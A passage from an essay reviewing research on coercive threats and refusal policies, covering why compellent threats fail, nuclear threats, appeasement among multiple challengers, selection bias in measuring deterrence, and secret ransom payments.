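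In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) offers another explanation. He puts strong states' success rate at only a third and argues that targets often expect to be punished even if they comply, just as a blackmailer's victim may fear that he will publish anyway. A more powerful challenger may find it harder to convince a target that it will hold back. The two explanations are compatible, because a target can fear both punishment now and new demands later.

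Threats seem to fail for reasons besides a lack of credibility. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes research on American threats in crises between 1945 and 2007, which found that the United States carried out every compellent threat that failed, yet its threats after the Cold War still failed more often than not. Nuclear threats may be different. *Standoffs*, by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, argues that nobody would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons to win a concession unless the challenger's own survival was at stake, because the consequences for the challenger would be too severe.

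Refusing every demand may not be a state's best policy. Treisman (2004) modelled a state with limited resources that faces several challengers, and found that it may have to appease one to be strong enough to deter the others. He gives Imperial Britain as an example of a state that did this successfully.

### The threats that nobody made

If a refusal policy works perfectly, there are no threats to record, because nobody threatens a target they know will refuse. Researchers can count threats that succeeded or failed, but not those that someone considered and dropped. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* treats this kind of selection as one of the main problems in measuring deterrence.

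Suppose a threatener has 100 possible targets. Half of them always refuse, and the other half each pay with probability 50%. If he threatens all of them, about 25 pay, so his success rate is about 25%. If he then learns to recognise the refusers and threatens only the other 50, about 25 still pay, and his success rate rises to about 50%. The rate rises because refusal now protects half the targets from being threatened, but a researcher who saw only the rate might think that targets had become more willing to pay.

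The same effect could explain part of Sechser's finding about weaker challengers. A state that would suffer badly in a war will make a threat only when it thinks the target is likely to comply. A strong state has less to lose from a war, so it can also make threats that are less likely to succeed. Weaker states would then have a higher success rate even if military power made no difference to how any target responded. Sechser cautions that these simple comparisons don't replace an analysis that accounts for other factors.

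Jenkins accepts that kidnappers might have taken more Americans hostage if the US government had routinely paid ransoms. Secret payments make this harder to check. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Government Will Not Pay Ransom* says there is plenty of evidence that European governments pay while denying it. If researchers classify a government as refusing to pay but kidnappers know that it pays, its citizens will seem to attract kidnappers despite a refusal policy, and refusal will look less effective than it is. Conversely, kidnappers may wrongly believe rumours that a refusing government has paid. In that case, the government suffers the full harm of refusing without deterring anyone.
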